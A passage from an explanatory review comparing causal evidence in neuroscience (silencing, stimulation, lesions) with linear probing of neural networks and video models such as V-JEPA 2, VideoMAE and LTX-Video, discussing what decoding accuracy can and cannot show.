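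Low confidence is ambiguous for the same reason. If a classifier is meant to show which of two memories someone has retrieved, a pattern near the boundary could mean that they retrieved both or neither. Researchers can add a neutral category to help tell these cases apart, but Gessell and colleagues object that nobody then knows what makes an item neutral for the classifier. The ambiguity matters less for the reaction-time studies if the test items belong to the trained categories, but it would matter if an experimenter applied a classifier trained to distinguish folding from carrying to a video of someone tearing a shirt.

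Gessell and colleagues conclude that robust evidence for neural representation will probably require interventions, such as stimulating the brain electrically or controlling neurons with light.

### Silencing an area that predicts the choice

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) illustrates why recordings are not enough to show that the brain uses a signal. Two monkeys watched a patch of motion for about a second, then reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. The team recorded from the motion-sensitive middle temporal area (MT) and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal lobe, where activity gradually rises or falls during the decision as if the neurons were adding up evidence.

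They used choice probability to measure how well a neuron's activity predicts the monkey's choices. It compares two trials with identical motion, one in which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred option and one in which it chose the other. Choice probability is the chance that the neuron was more active in the first. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's activity doesn't help predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly.

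Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one area or the other. They estimate that each injection silenced a sphere with a radius of about 2.5 millimetres. Sensitivity here is how steeply the monkey's choices change with the strength of the motion:

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
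| Loss of sensitivity (%) | 68.5 | 3.7 (not significant) |

The monkeys could apparently do the task without the area that better predicted their choices. When Katz and colleagues moved the motion to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons did not cover, the monkeys' performance recovered, so silencing MT had not simply made them drowsy.

When many neurons contribute to a decision, each should have a low choice probability. Suppose a monkey decides by adding up the activity of 100 equally noisy, independent neurons. Each neuron supplies a hundredth of the variance in the total, so its correlation with the total is √(1/100) = 0.1. If the noise is normally distributed, that gives a choice probability of about 0.545, even though the decision depends entirely on these neurons. Real neurons share some of their noise, so we can't infer from the measured value of 0.54 how many neurons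 the monkeys used. A neuron that only received a signal of the decision after it was made could have a choice probability close to 1.

The drug did affect LIP, so a failed injection does not explain the lack of an effect on decisions about motion. In a separate task, the monkeys could choose freely between two remembered targets, and silencing LIP made them choose the target on the side opposite the injection about 9 per cent less often. Their eye movements to that side also became less accurate, by 0.36 degrees on average.

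One explanation is that LIP's decision signals arrive from elsewhere. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) uses silencing to separate such signals from local ones. The experimenters recorded local field potentials (slow voltage changes near an electrode) in MT or the visual area V4 of four monkeys, and compared how well these voltages predicted choices before and after silencing the surrounding neurons. Any predictive signal that remains after silencing must come from outside the silenced tissue. According to the study, signals from different sources appear at different frequencies, so a decoder that uses all frequencies would mix them.

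### Backup routes

Katz and colleagues acknowledged that LIP might normally help with the decision and that other areas might take over when it is silenced. They looked for signs of such compensation within and across sessions but found none. They also placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, so that the other hemisphere could help less, and still saw no clear effect.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, did find such compensation after silencing about 1.5 times as much tissue. Two of their monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere made all four choose the target on the opposite side less often during the first 100 trials. In the sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were right only about 60 per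 cent of the time when the correct target was on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere, and 80 to 100 per cent of the time when it was on the same side.

The bias had almost disappeared by about 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. It also weakened over successive sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. When Jeurissen and colleagues offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides at the end of the experiment, they still strongly preferred the unaffected side. The monkeys had adapted to the loss of LIP in the decision task but had not recovered from its effects in general.

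Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections left many relevant neurons active, which would have made the effect smaller and the compensation faster. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier experiment gave the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time. But Katz and colleagues repeated the test with the kind of moving dots used in earlier research and again found no disruption, so it seems more likely that the injections silenced too little tissue.

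LIP's contribution is less clear. Silencing it mainly made the monkeys favour one side, but inconsistently affected their sensitivity to the stimulus. Katz and colleagues had also found a preference for one side, but only when the monkeys could choose freely. LIP might therefore influence where a monkey wants to look without supplying evidence about the motion. Jeurissen and colleagues' results fit this account, but they also fit the authors' own explanation, which is that LIP in the other hemisphere also carries the evidence for both options, so weakening the evidence in one hemisphere should mostly produce a bias.

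Silencing an area that the brain uses may have no effect on behavior if another area carries the same signal. Suppose a later area adds two copies of the evidence that the motion is to the right, each with a value of +3, and the monkey chooses right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative. Silencing either copy leaves +3, so the monkey still chooses right. An experimenter who silenced the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was used. Changing one copy from +3 to −5 would make the sum −2, and the monkey would choose left. Replacing a signal with a false one can therefore reveal a use that silencing misses.

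In this example the backup already existed, but the brain can also reorganise. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, a review, describes fMRI experiments in which researchers silenced LIP in one hemisphere. When monkeys still chose a target on the affected side, activity increased in several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres. The increase looks like compensation, but it does not prove that those areas made the choice possible.

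A positive result can also mislead. Silencing one area changes the input to every area it connects to, so behaviour may suffer because a distant area no longer works properly. Silencing also removes everything the area does, so the loss of sensitivity after silencing MT shows that the monkeys needed something there, but not that they read out the direction of motion. The stimulation experiment by Salzman and colleagues is better evidence that they did, because it biased the monkeys' judgements towards a particular direction.

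### Decoding and silencing across the mouse brain

Experiments on one or two brain areas can't show how often the brain fails to use information that can be decoded from it. Two large studies of mice cover more areas. One recorded from most of the brain, and the other compared recordings with the effects of silencing areas across its upper surface.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports International Brain Laboratory recordings from 279 brain areas, made with 699 probes in 139 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mice turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. During the last tenth of a second before a mouse moved, classifiers could decode which way it was about to turn the wheel from many regions, including parts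 of the hindbrain, thalamus and cerebellum, and even the primary visual cortex.

Some of this decoding may reflect variables that are correlated with the choice. The mice turned the correct way on 81.4 per cent of trials, so a decoder could predict the choice about four times in five from a region that registered only the side of the pattern. Meshulam and colleagues note that their decoding analysis does not separate such variables, so they also tested individual neurons while holding the other variables constant. In this stricter test, only 0.5 per cent of neurons distinguished the pattern's side in the first tenth of a second after it appeared.

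The map contains no silencing experiments, but *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) reports some on a similar task. Patterns appeared on one side, both sides or neither, and mice had to turn a wheel to bring the one with higher contrast to the centre, or keep the wheel still if there was no pattern. The team imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex and trained decoders on the signal at each location. They could decode the presence of a pattern mainly from visual cortex and part of the frontal cortex, and an upcoming movement from most of the imaged regions, most strongly from the primary motor and somatosensory areas.

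In other mice, Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced one of 52 cortical sites at a time by shining a laser through the skull to activate inhibitory neurons. When patterns of equal contrast appeared on both sides, silencing visual cortex reduced choices of the pattern on the opposite side by 35 per cent, and silencing the frontal area reduced them by 22 per cent. Silencing biased choices more at sites whose activity better revealed the presence of a pattern.

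For movement, decoding did not predict the effect of silencing in this way. Activity in the primary motor and somatosensory areas gave the clearest sign that a mouse was about to move, but silencing these areas did not change how often it moved, even with a stronger laser. Silencing the motor area only reduced the wheel's peak speed, by about 21 per cent. Zatka-Haas and colleagues suggest that most of this activity may come from circuits elsewhere that start the movement, or relate to fidgeting and other movements that the task doesn't require. They acknowledge that other areas might have compensated, and that a signal spread over the whole cortex might persist when any one site is silenced.

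They also tested a specific linear readout. Let V_L and V_R be the activity of the left and right visual cortex, and M_L and M_R that of the left and right frontal area. The model computes the evidence for choosing the left and right patterns as weighted sums:

Z_L = a_L + v_c V_R + v_i V_L + m_c M_R + m_i M_L

Z_R = a_R + v_c V_L + v_i V_R + m_c M_L + m_i M_R

The probability of choosing left divided by the probability of not moving is exp(Z_L), and the same ratio for choosing right is exp(Z_R). Zatka-Haas and colleagues fitted the weights to the recordings and choices, without using the silencing results. The fitted v_c was positive and v_i was negative, while m_c and m_i were both positive.

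These signs lead to different predictions for silencing the two areas. The right visual cortex responds to a pattern on the left. Silencing it sets V_R to zero, which lowers the evidence for left and, because v_i is negative, raises the evidence for right, so the mouse should turn the wrong way more often. Setting M_R to zero lowers the evidence for both sides, so the mouse should fail to move more often but not turn the wrong way more often. Further experiments gave results close to both predictions.

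This is unusually good evidence that the brain reads out a decodable signal, because a weighted sum fitted to recordings predicted the effect of an intervention. But Zatka-Haas and colleagues included only the visual and frontal areas in the model because silencing had already shown that they mattered. Decoding alone would have suggested including the motor and somatosensory areas too. The model also uses the total activity of each area, so it does not show which pattern of activity across individual neurons is read by later circuits.

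### Brain damage and the understanding of roles

Monkeys judging motion and mice turning wheels need only one or two features of a stimulus and don't have to bind a participant to a role. The most relevant causal evidence on understanding who did what to whom comes from people with brain damage. Wu, Waller and Chatterjee (2007), in *The functional neuroanatomy of thematic role and locative relational knowledge*, studied 14 people with left-hemisphere damage. Damage to the lateral temporal cortex was associated with difficulty understanding roles such as agent and patient, while damage to frontal and parietal areas was associated with difficulty understanding spatial relations, such as one object being above another.

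Problems with individual nouns or verbs did not explain the difficulties with roles, and the contrast with spatial relations makes a general loss of comprehension a less likely explanation. This supports the idea that the left temporal region from which Frankland and Greene decoded roles, or tissue close to it, contributes to understanding them.

But we can learn little about the code from this result. Strokes and other injuries often destroy several square centimetres of cortex along with the connections beneath it, so the critical damage may lie outside the area where decoding succeeded. Even if it lies inside, losing the region removes every pattern there at once. The same difficulty would follow whether the brain used separate areas for agents and patients, overlapping patterns for the two roles, or a code that no linear classifier could read. People with brain damage may also have recovered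 abilities by using other areas, in which case the damage would reveal only some of the regions that healthy people use.

The experiments that decoded actors, verbs, objects and roles from people's brains recorded activity without changing it. Frankland and Greene came closest to testing readout by finding that patterns in the temporal region predicted the amygdala's response to a disturbing sentence, but this is still a correlation between activity in two regions. The causal evidence that a region helps with roles is therefore modest, and these experiments provide none for separate actor, verb and object codes.

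A direct test would resemble the stimulation of MT. A viewer would watch a dog chase a man while an experimenter altered the activity that supposedly marks the dog as the agent. If the brain uses that code, the viewer should report that the man chased the dog, but still recognise the man, the dog and the chase.

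## How far a network's activations can be treated like a brain scan

An experimenter can record every activation in a video model and change any of them, but cannot yet find and alter the activity that marks a dog as the agent in someone's brain. Recording every activation removes the errors that come from measuring a brain, but it does not show whether the network uses what a classifier decodes. In one respect it makes the problem worse, because a probe can pick up traces of information that are too faint for any scanner to detect and have no effect on the network's output.

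### Problems that disappear and problems that remain

Barbu and colleagues had one snapshot of the brain per clip, with voxels about three millimetres across, each large enough to hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. In a network, an experimenter can save the same numbers that the next layer receives. Running the same clip again normally gives the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences.

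Several problems with brain decoding therefore don't arise in a network. Its activations have no delay from blood flow, and no slow drift from which a probe could decode when a recording was made. The signals of two kinds of neuron can cancel out within a voxel, as may happen in the macaque face patches, but a network's activations can be read separately. Decoding errors are also easier to interpret. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that when a brain classifier is above chance but far from perfect, its errors could come from noisy measurements or from neural patterns that no linear boundary separates. A network has no measurement noise, so the errors come from the activations themselves or from too little training data.

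Experimenters can reintroduce pooling by averaging activations over blocks. If each block's activations represent only what is in that part of the picture, a dog on the left and a man on the right give the same average as a man on the left and a dog on the right, even though the activations in the separate blocks differ between the two scenes.

Other problems also apply to networks, because the scanner doesn't cause them. If the people who fold things in the videos usually wear red, a probe for "fold" can succeed by detecting red. The probe's weights are still hard to interpret, because variation in other features affects them as noise does in a scan. In the two-voxel example, voxel 2 could be an activation that tracks the picture's brightness, which the classifier subtracts. An experimenter can inspect every connection to later layers, which is impossible in a human brain, but a large network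 has so many connections that this rarely reveals which features affect the answer.

### Exact measurements of things that don't matter

Noise limits what a brain classifier can find, so any feature it decodes must have a reasonably strong effect on the recording. A probe has no such limit. Suppose two activations depend on the brightness of a video and, very slightly, on its verb, which is +1 for folding and −1 for carrying:

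x₁ = 5 × brightness + 0.01 × verb

x₂ = brightness

The probe can compute x₁ − 5x₂ = 0.01 × verb, which is positive for every folding video and negative for every carrying video. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each measurement gives the score noise with a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1, about 500 times the signal, and lowers the accuracy from 100 per cent to 50.1 per cent. Later layers could use the same tiny difference, but there is no reason to expect them to unless it helps with the task the network was trained on.

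In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. One feature was the value at one fixed position in the list. Before any training, a linear classifier could decode this value with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the layer just before the output. The networks had not yet learned to output the feature, but their random weights passed along much of the input.

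Training doesn't make everything in that layer relevant either. In a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out that the network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of the layer can affect its behaviour. A probe can still decode information from the others. Ivanova and colleagues cite a similar result from language research. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a property at random into half of a network's inputs, and probes could decode it even though it was irrelevant to the task.

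### How many labellings a linear classifier can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many weights a linear classifier needs to fit its training data whatever the labels are. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) explains his argument. Let n be the number of weights, including the constant b, and p the number of recordings. C(n, p) is the number of ways a linear classifier can sort the recordings into two groups. Cover assumes that the recordings are in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three points on a line in a two-dimensional plot.

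Now add one more recording. For some of the existing sortings, the boundary can pass exactly through the new point without changing the groups. A slight nudge then puts the point on either side, so each of these sortings gives two new ones. Every other sorting gives only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so there are C(n − 1, p) sortings of the kind that double. Therefore

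C(n, p + 1) = C(n, p) + C(n − 1, p)

and the solution is

C(n, p) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose n−1)]

The earlier code in which folding makes exactly one of two activations equal to 1 has four possible patterns, and the classifier has three weights, including the constant. By the formula, the classifier can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. It can't produce that code's labelling or the same labelling with "fold" and "carry" swapped.

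When there are no more recordings than weights, the formula gives 2ᵖ, so the classifier can fit every labelling. Barbu and colleagues trained on 7 × 72 = 504 scans with an average of 1,084 voxels, so a linear classifier could fit all 2⁵⁰⁴ ways of dividing those scans into two groups. Three such classifiers could together separate three verbs.

A linear classifier can still fit half of all labellings when there are twice as many recordings as weights, which here would be 2,170 recordings. With this many weights, the share it can fit drops sharply around that point, close to the step function described in the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019). It could fit 99.99 per cent of labellings at 2,000 recordings, but only about one in a million at 2,400.

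The video encoder described earlier produces 2,304 blocks of 1,024 activations. A probe on the average of these blocks has 1,025 weights, so it could fit any labelling of 1,025 clips and half of the possible labellings of 2,050 clips. A probe on the separate blocks has nearly 2.4 million weights and could fit any labelling of more than two million clips.

These figures are upper limits for a network, because its activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's result to data that occupy fewer dimensions than there are measurements. If the averaged activations for a set of clips varied along only 60 dimensions, a probe could fit half the labellings of about 120 clips, not 2,050. In a brain scan, random noise spreads the recordings over every dimension, so Cover's count applies almost exactly.

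For both brains and networks, a decoder's accuracy is informative only on held-out data. For a network, this data must come from new clips, because running the same clip again produces identical activations. A claim that actor, verb and object have separate codes also requires testing the decoder on combinations of them that were left out of training.

### Random labels, untrained networks and raw pixels

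A probe can do well on a held-out test by memorising items that also appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this can help. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model that computes a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random tag that was the same wherever the word appeared. If "chair" is tag 17 in the training sentences, it is also tag 17 in the test sentences, so a probe can succeed by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

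Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity. They tested linear probes and probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, on two trained layers of ELMo and on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Activations | Linear, real tags | Linear, random tags | Nonlinear, real tags | Nonlinear, random tags |
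|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| First trained layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| Second trained layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

The nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. The gap between real and random tags was much larger for the linear probe, but it still learned most of the random tags.

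For videos, an experimenter could give each pairing of actor and object a random "verb" and keep it fixed across clips. A probe that predicts these labels on new clips must be identifying the pairing and applying the label it learned for it. Kilgallen and colleagues used meaningless groups of pictures with EEG for much the same purpose.

A different check is to shuffle the labels completely. Even a probe that memorises everything should then be at chance on new data, so a higher score means information has leaked from the training data into the test. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels in a bracket-matching task. Its control probes scored about 24 per cent, the level that position alone allows, while the real probes scored 100 per cent.

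Experimenters can also design a control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a language model's activations at different positions. A probe could do well just by identifying the position and predicting its usual success rate. The paper shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls. With the folding videos, one could shuffle the verb labels among clips in which the actor moves the same distance. A real probe that did no better than this control would probably be measuring distance.

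Low selectivity suggests that a probe may have memorised its answers, but does not prove that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are best solved by pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Control accuracy also depends on the network, not just the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model.

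Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture tests whether training made the feature decodable. In Hewitt and Liang's results, a linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on the untrained network and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, so most of the accuracy did not depend on what those layers had learned. But this comparison cannot show that the trained network does not use the feature. Lampinen and colleagues could decode the single-input feature before training, and the trained network still used it to produce its answers.

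Another baseline is a probe trained directly on pixels. If it can distinguish folding from leaving, a probe's success on the activations needn't reflect anything the network has computed. A single-frame baseline tests whether the probe needs information from more than one moment. One frame is enough to recognise a chair, and a frame showing a half-folded shirt may also reveal the verb. Joseph and colleagues reduced such cues by using pairs of physically possible and impossible clips that differ only at one critical frame.

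Limiting the probe's capacity makes memorisation harder. When Hewitt and Liang cut the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on random tags in the first trained layer fell from 92.8 to 80.6 per cent, while its accuracy on real tags barely changed. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. But too tight a limit can hide real information. Ivanova and colleagues note that nobody has systematically shown that simpler probes are better at finding the features that affect behaviour.

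### Does the next layer read like a probe?

A unit in the next layer of a network typically computes a weighted sum of activations, adds a constant and then applies a nonlinear function. A linear probe does the same calculation up to the last step. It resembles a biological neuron less closely because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, many of the computations in a neuron's dendrites are nonlinear. If a linear probe can decode "fold" from a single block, a unit with the right weights could too.

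However, the next layer computes only certain weighted sums, and the probe's sum may not be among them. A probe on separate blocks can compute sums that no single part of the next layer could, because it can have different weights for each of the 2,304 blocks, whereas a transformer applies the same weights to every block. An attention head, which combines information from different blocks, can only make a block's whole contribution larger or smaller. The next layers may also extract information that the probe misses, because their nonlinear steps can recover a verb from a code like the earlier two-activation one.

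Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make the most ambitious version of the architectural argument. They consider language models, which pass information through several linear maps, including the final one that gives every possible next word a score. If W is such a map and h is the list of activations, then reading a feature through it means computing some weighted sum of its outputs, with weights φ:

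φ·(Wh) = (Wᵀφ)·h = w·h

If a model reads a feature from its activations h by computing w·h, then w·h must be the same whenever the feature has the same value, and the activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. For example, if the model reads "France" this way from both "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille", the activations for the two sentences must have the same component along w. A linear probe can find the feature by learning w.

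This is a good explanation of why linear probes often work, since a probe should be able to decode any feature that a network reads linearly. But successful decoding doesn't imply that the network reads the feature. The theorem's definition requires only that a suitable φ exists, whether or not the network ever computes that sum. This condition is very weak for the final map, because a language model usually has far more possible words than activations, so almost any weighted sum of the activations can also be written as a weighted sum of the word scores. Even a faint feature that the network doesn't use would meet the definition.

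Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output, in place of the usual linear one, to do division in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. The model got about 95 per cent of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 per cent. That is still well above chance with 97 possible answers, so the answer was linearly decodable by the usual standard, but the probe missed most of the information the output used. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too, so a model with a nonlinear output can use a linear format but doesn't need one.

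The argument applies less directly to a video model such as V-JEPA 2, whose encoder was trained with a separate predictor network and has no linear map to word scores. Its attention heads copy information through linear maps, but which blocks they copy from is determined by multiplying activations. Saurez and colleagues exclude features that work through this kind of nonlinear routing. That could matter for binding, since a model might use attention between blocks to link a dog to its movement.

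In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a system uses information that can't be linearly decoded. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the computer uses numbers that the encryption is designed to make unreadable. This method is too slow for many practical purposes, and networks probably favour simpler formats.

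### Strong signals and important features

Ivanova and colleagues explicitly tried to apply lessons from brain decoding to artificial networks. They mainly recommend choosing the probe to suit the question. Any decoder, however powerful, can be used to test whether information is present at all. A decoder used to test whether later layers could use the information should resemble those layers. They recommend an encoding model, which predicts the activations from the features, for finding out which of two sets of features better describes a layer. They suggest that a layer is closer to a phonetic processor if phonetic features explain more of the variation in its activations than syntactic features do.

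Work by Lampinen and colleagues casts doubt on that last inference. Besides the single-input feature, their network had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. It learned both tasks perfectly, and in the layer before the output, the two features played the same role, determining one answer each. Yet the easy single-input feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer, while the hard odd-or-even feature explained only about 5 per cent. An encoding model would suggest that the layer mostly processed the easy feature.

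Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features by changing the layer's activations along the direction associated with each one. They could reverse the network's output for either feature without affecting the other, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change. Part of the imbalance in variance arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. A feature that was present in fewer training examples also took up less variance, even when the network's output for it was always correct.

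A linear probe is less vulnerable to this bias, because in noiseless activations it can decode a weak feature as accurately as a strong one. A scanner's noise would bring the bias back. The easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, so its two values are √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far apart. Enough noise to reduce decoding accuracy to 84 per cent for the easy feature would reduce it to about 62 per cent for the hard one. The gap between the verb and actor scores in the folding experiment could have a similar cause, though nobody knows whether brains share this imbalance.

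Networks do not always represent the easier feature more strongly. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and certain training methods slightly favoured the hard feature in the small networks. The results for relations were more consistent. Image networks were shown pictures of three objects and had to report the properties of one object and whether the other two matched. At the last stage that still processed the image as a whole, the properties accounted for more variance in the activations than the relations did, although the difference had almost disappeared by the layer before the output. Agent and patient are relations too, so a video model's activations might vary much more with who is in the scene than with who is chasing whom, even if the model relies on both.

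## What linear probes recover from video models

Linear probes can recover the speed and direction of a moving object from a video model and, on some tests, whether an event is physically possible. There is much less evidence about verbs and objects. Video models do well on standard tests of action recognition, but the classifiers used in those tests rely on attention, which makes them far more powerful than a linear probe. In many of the tests, a classifier can also guess the action from the place or the objects in view.

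### Three kinds of video model

V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, learn by predicting activations. An encoder processes a clip with some blocks missing, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the activations that the missing blocks would have produced. The target activations come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives the whole clip. In V-JEPA 2, only the missing blocks count towards the training error. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, suspected that this did not push the encoder to keep local detail in the visible blocks. When they made the visible blocks count too, a linear probe's score for labelling the parts of an image rose from 22.2 to 33.8 out of 100. But accuracy at recognising actions fell from 72.8 to 62.5 per cent, and recovered only when they also trained the model to predict the activations of intermediate layers. Linear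 probe results therefore depend partly on training details that have little to do with how much the model has learned.

VideoMAE also learns by filling in missing blocks, but it predicts their pixels. An encoder processes the few visible blocks, and a decoder uses the encoder's output to reconstruct the rest. After training, researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. Predicting pixels trains the encoder to preserve visual detail, even when that detail doesn't matter to the event. VideoMAE-v2 is an improved version.

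Diffusion models such as LTX-Video generate videos from text. They learn to remove noise from videos during training, then generate a new video by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. An experimenter who probes such a model has to choose a noise level as well as a layer, because the activations for the same clip differ at every step.

### Speed and direction

Joseph and colleagues probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of the largest VideoMAE-v2. They first used linear probes on averaged activations to distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near chance (50 per cent) in the early layers and jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network. It was highest in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The large VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump,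 but its smaller versions did not show it reliably.

To find out which aspects of motion the models represent, the researchers made 392 counterbalanced clips of a rolling ball, with seven starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. Probes could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers but could not reliably decode its direction until about a third of the way through the models, where the possible–impossible probes also began to succeed.

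The early layers contain some information about direction, but it is spread across the blocks and tied to particular places in the picture. In the smallest V-JEPA 2 model tested, which has 24 layers, a probe could begin to read the ball's direction from a single block at around layer 8. From about that depth, a probe trained on blocks from one half of the picture also worked on blocks from the other half, so the direction is available in much the same format across the picture.

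Many units in these layers have a preferred direction, and their activation falls off smoothly as the ball's direction θ moves away from it:

activation = a + b cos θ + c sin θ

Units tuned to different directions together cover the full circle, much like neurons in the motion areas of a monkey's brain. Two dimensions would be enough to store cos θ and sin θ, but the models spread direction over many more. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the part of the activations it used, trained another on the rest, and repeated this until the probes performed at chance. For the ball's direction this took about 40 to 50 rounds, and up to 80 near the output. Some of the later probes may have found traces too faint to affect anything, so these numbers are better read as upper limits on how many dimensions the model uses. Still, a single successful probe finds only a small part of the code,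 so it is a poor guide to what an experimenter would have to change to steer the model.

Joseph and colleagues also compared the weights of the direction probes with those of the possible–impossible probes and found no more overlap than between random sets of weights. They concluded that the model does not reuse its representation of direction when it distinguishes possible from impossible events. The low overlap is not enough to show this. Some of a probe's weights may only cancel noise, as in the two-voxel example, so two probes can have very different weights even if they use the same feature. Also, a ball that suddenly reverses is impossible because its direction changed, whichever way it was going. A later layer could detect the change by comparing directions at two moments, and the result need not align with the probe weights for any particular direction.

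CLEVRER is a set of computer-generated videos in which several objects move and collide, so motion has to be matched to the right object, unlike in videos of a single ball. Joseph and colleagues trained a separate linear probe to decode velocity for each of 48 kinds of object, defined by colour, shape and material. Accuracy rose at about the same depth as before, but even the best probes explained only about a third of the variation in velocity.

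Probes could do that well even if the models did not bind motions to objects. Suppose that k objects, including the red cube, move independently and equally fast on average, and that a layer carries only the sum of their velocities. The cube's velocity accounts for 1/k of the variance in the sum, so its correlation with the sum is 1/√k. A probe could therefore explain 1/k of the variance in the cube's velocity, or a third with three moving objects. These results are weak evidence that the models tie each motion to the right object.

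### How much depends on the probe

Punzo and colleagues compared all three kinds of model on pairs of plausible and implausible videos, again counting a pair only if the probe got both videos right. The linear and nonlinear probes received averaged activations, while the attention-based probe received the blocks separately. These are the percentages of pairs correct at each model's best layer:

| Model | Linear | Small nonlinear network | Attention-based |
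|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

Guessing separately for each video would get 25 per cent of pairs right. The linear probes beat that, but by much less than the other two kinds of probe. The ranking of the models also changes with the probe. LTX-Video has the highest linear score and the lowest attention-based score, so two experimenters who each used only one of these probes could reach opposite conclusions.

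An attention-based probe can compare blocks from different moments, so it can detect that an object has jumped even if the activations encode only the object's position in each frame. When Punzo and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels, the probes' scores fell to between 9 and 17 per cent. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores, but this control does not show whether the model or the probe compared the different moments.

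The linear scores are well below the 85 to 95 per cent that Joseph and colleagues found for V-JEPA 2, partly because they count pairs of videos rather than single videos. A probe that is right about 90 per cent of single videos, with independent errors, would get 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pairs right. On the same assumption, a pair score of 47.9 per cent corresponds to only about 69 per cent of single videos, so the videos must also be harder for a linear probe. The best layer differs too. On these pairs, the linear probe did best at the last of V-JEPA 2's 40 layers, which does not fit a general decline towards the output.

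Punzo and colleagues also tested how much of the score depends on movement. When they replaced each test clip with one of its frames, repeated, the score of the attention-based probe for the first V-JEPA fell from 95 to 11 per cent. Shuffling the frames reduced it only to 72 per cent, so much of the information doesn't depend on their order. They did not retrain the probes on the altered clips, and a probe trained on still frames might do better. On a second benchmark, shuffling the frames did not change V-JEPA 2.1's score with either a linear or an attention-based probe. That benchmark had only 51 test scenes, but the result suggests that some of its impossible events can be recognised without knowing what happened first.

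The training method seems to matter less than the probe. Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders of the same size and found that most differences between them were not statistically significant, though V-JEPA was better on the pairs.

### Eight symbols for five actions

A probe needs labels, and it may find a distinction that accounts for very little of the model's activity. Liu (2026, *Probing the Latent World*) tried to avoid this by sorting V-JEPA 2's activations into eight groups, or symbols, without labels. Liu then checked whether videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching received different symbols.

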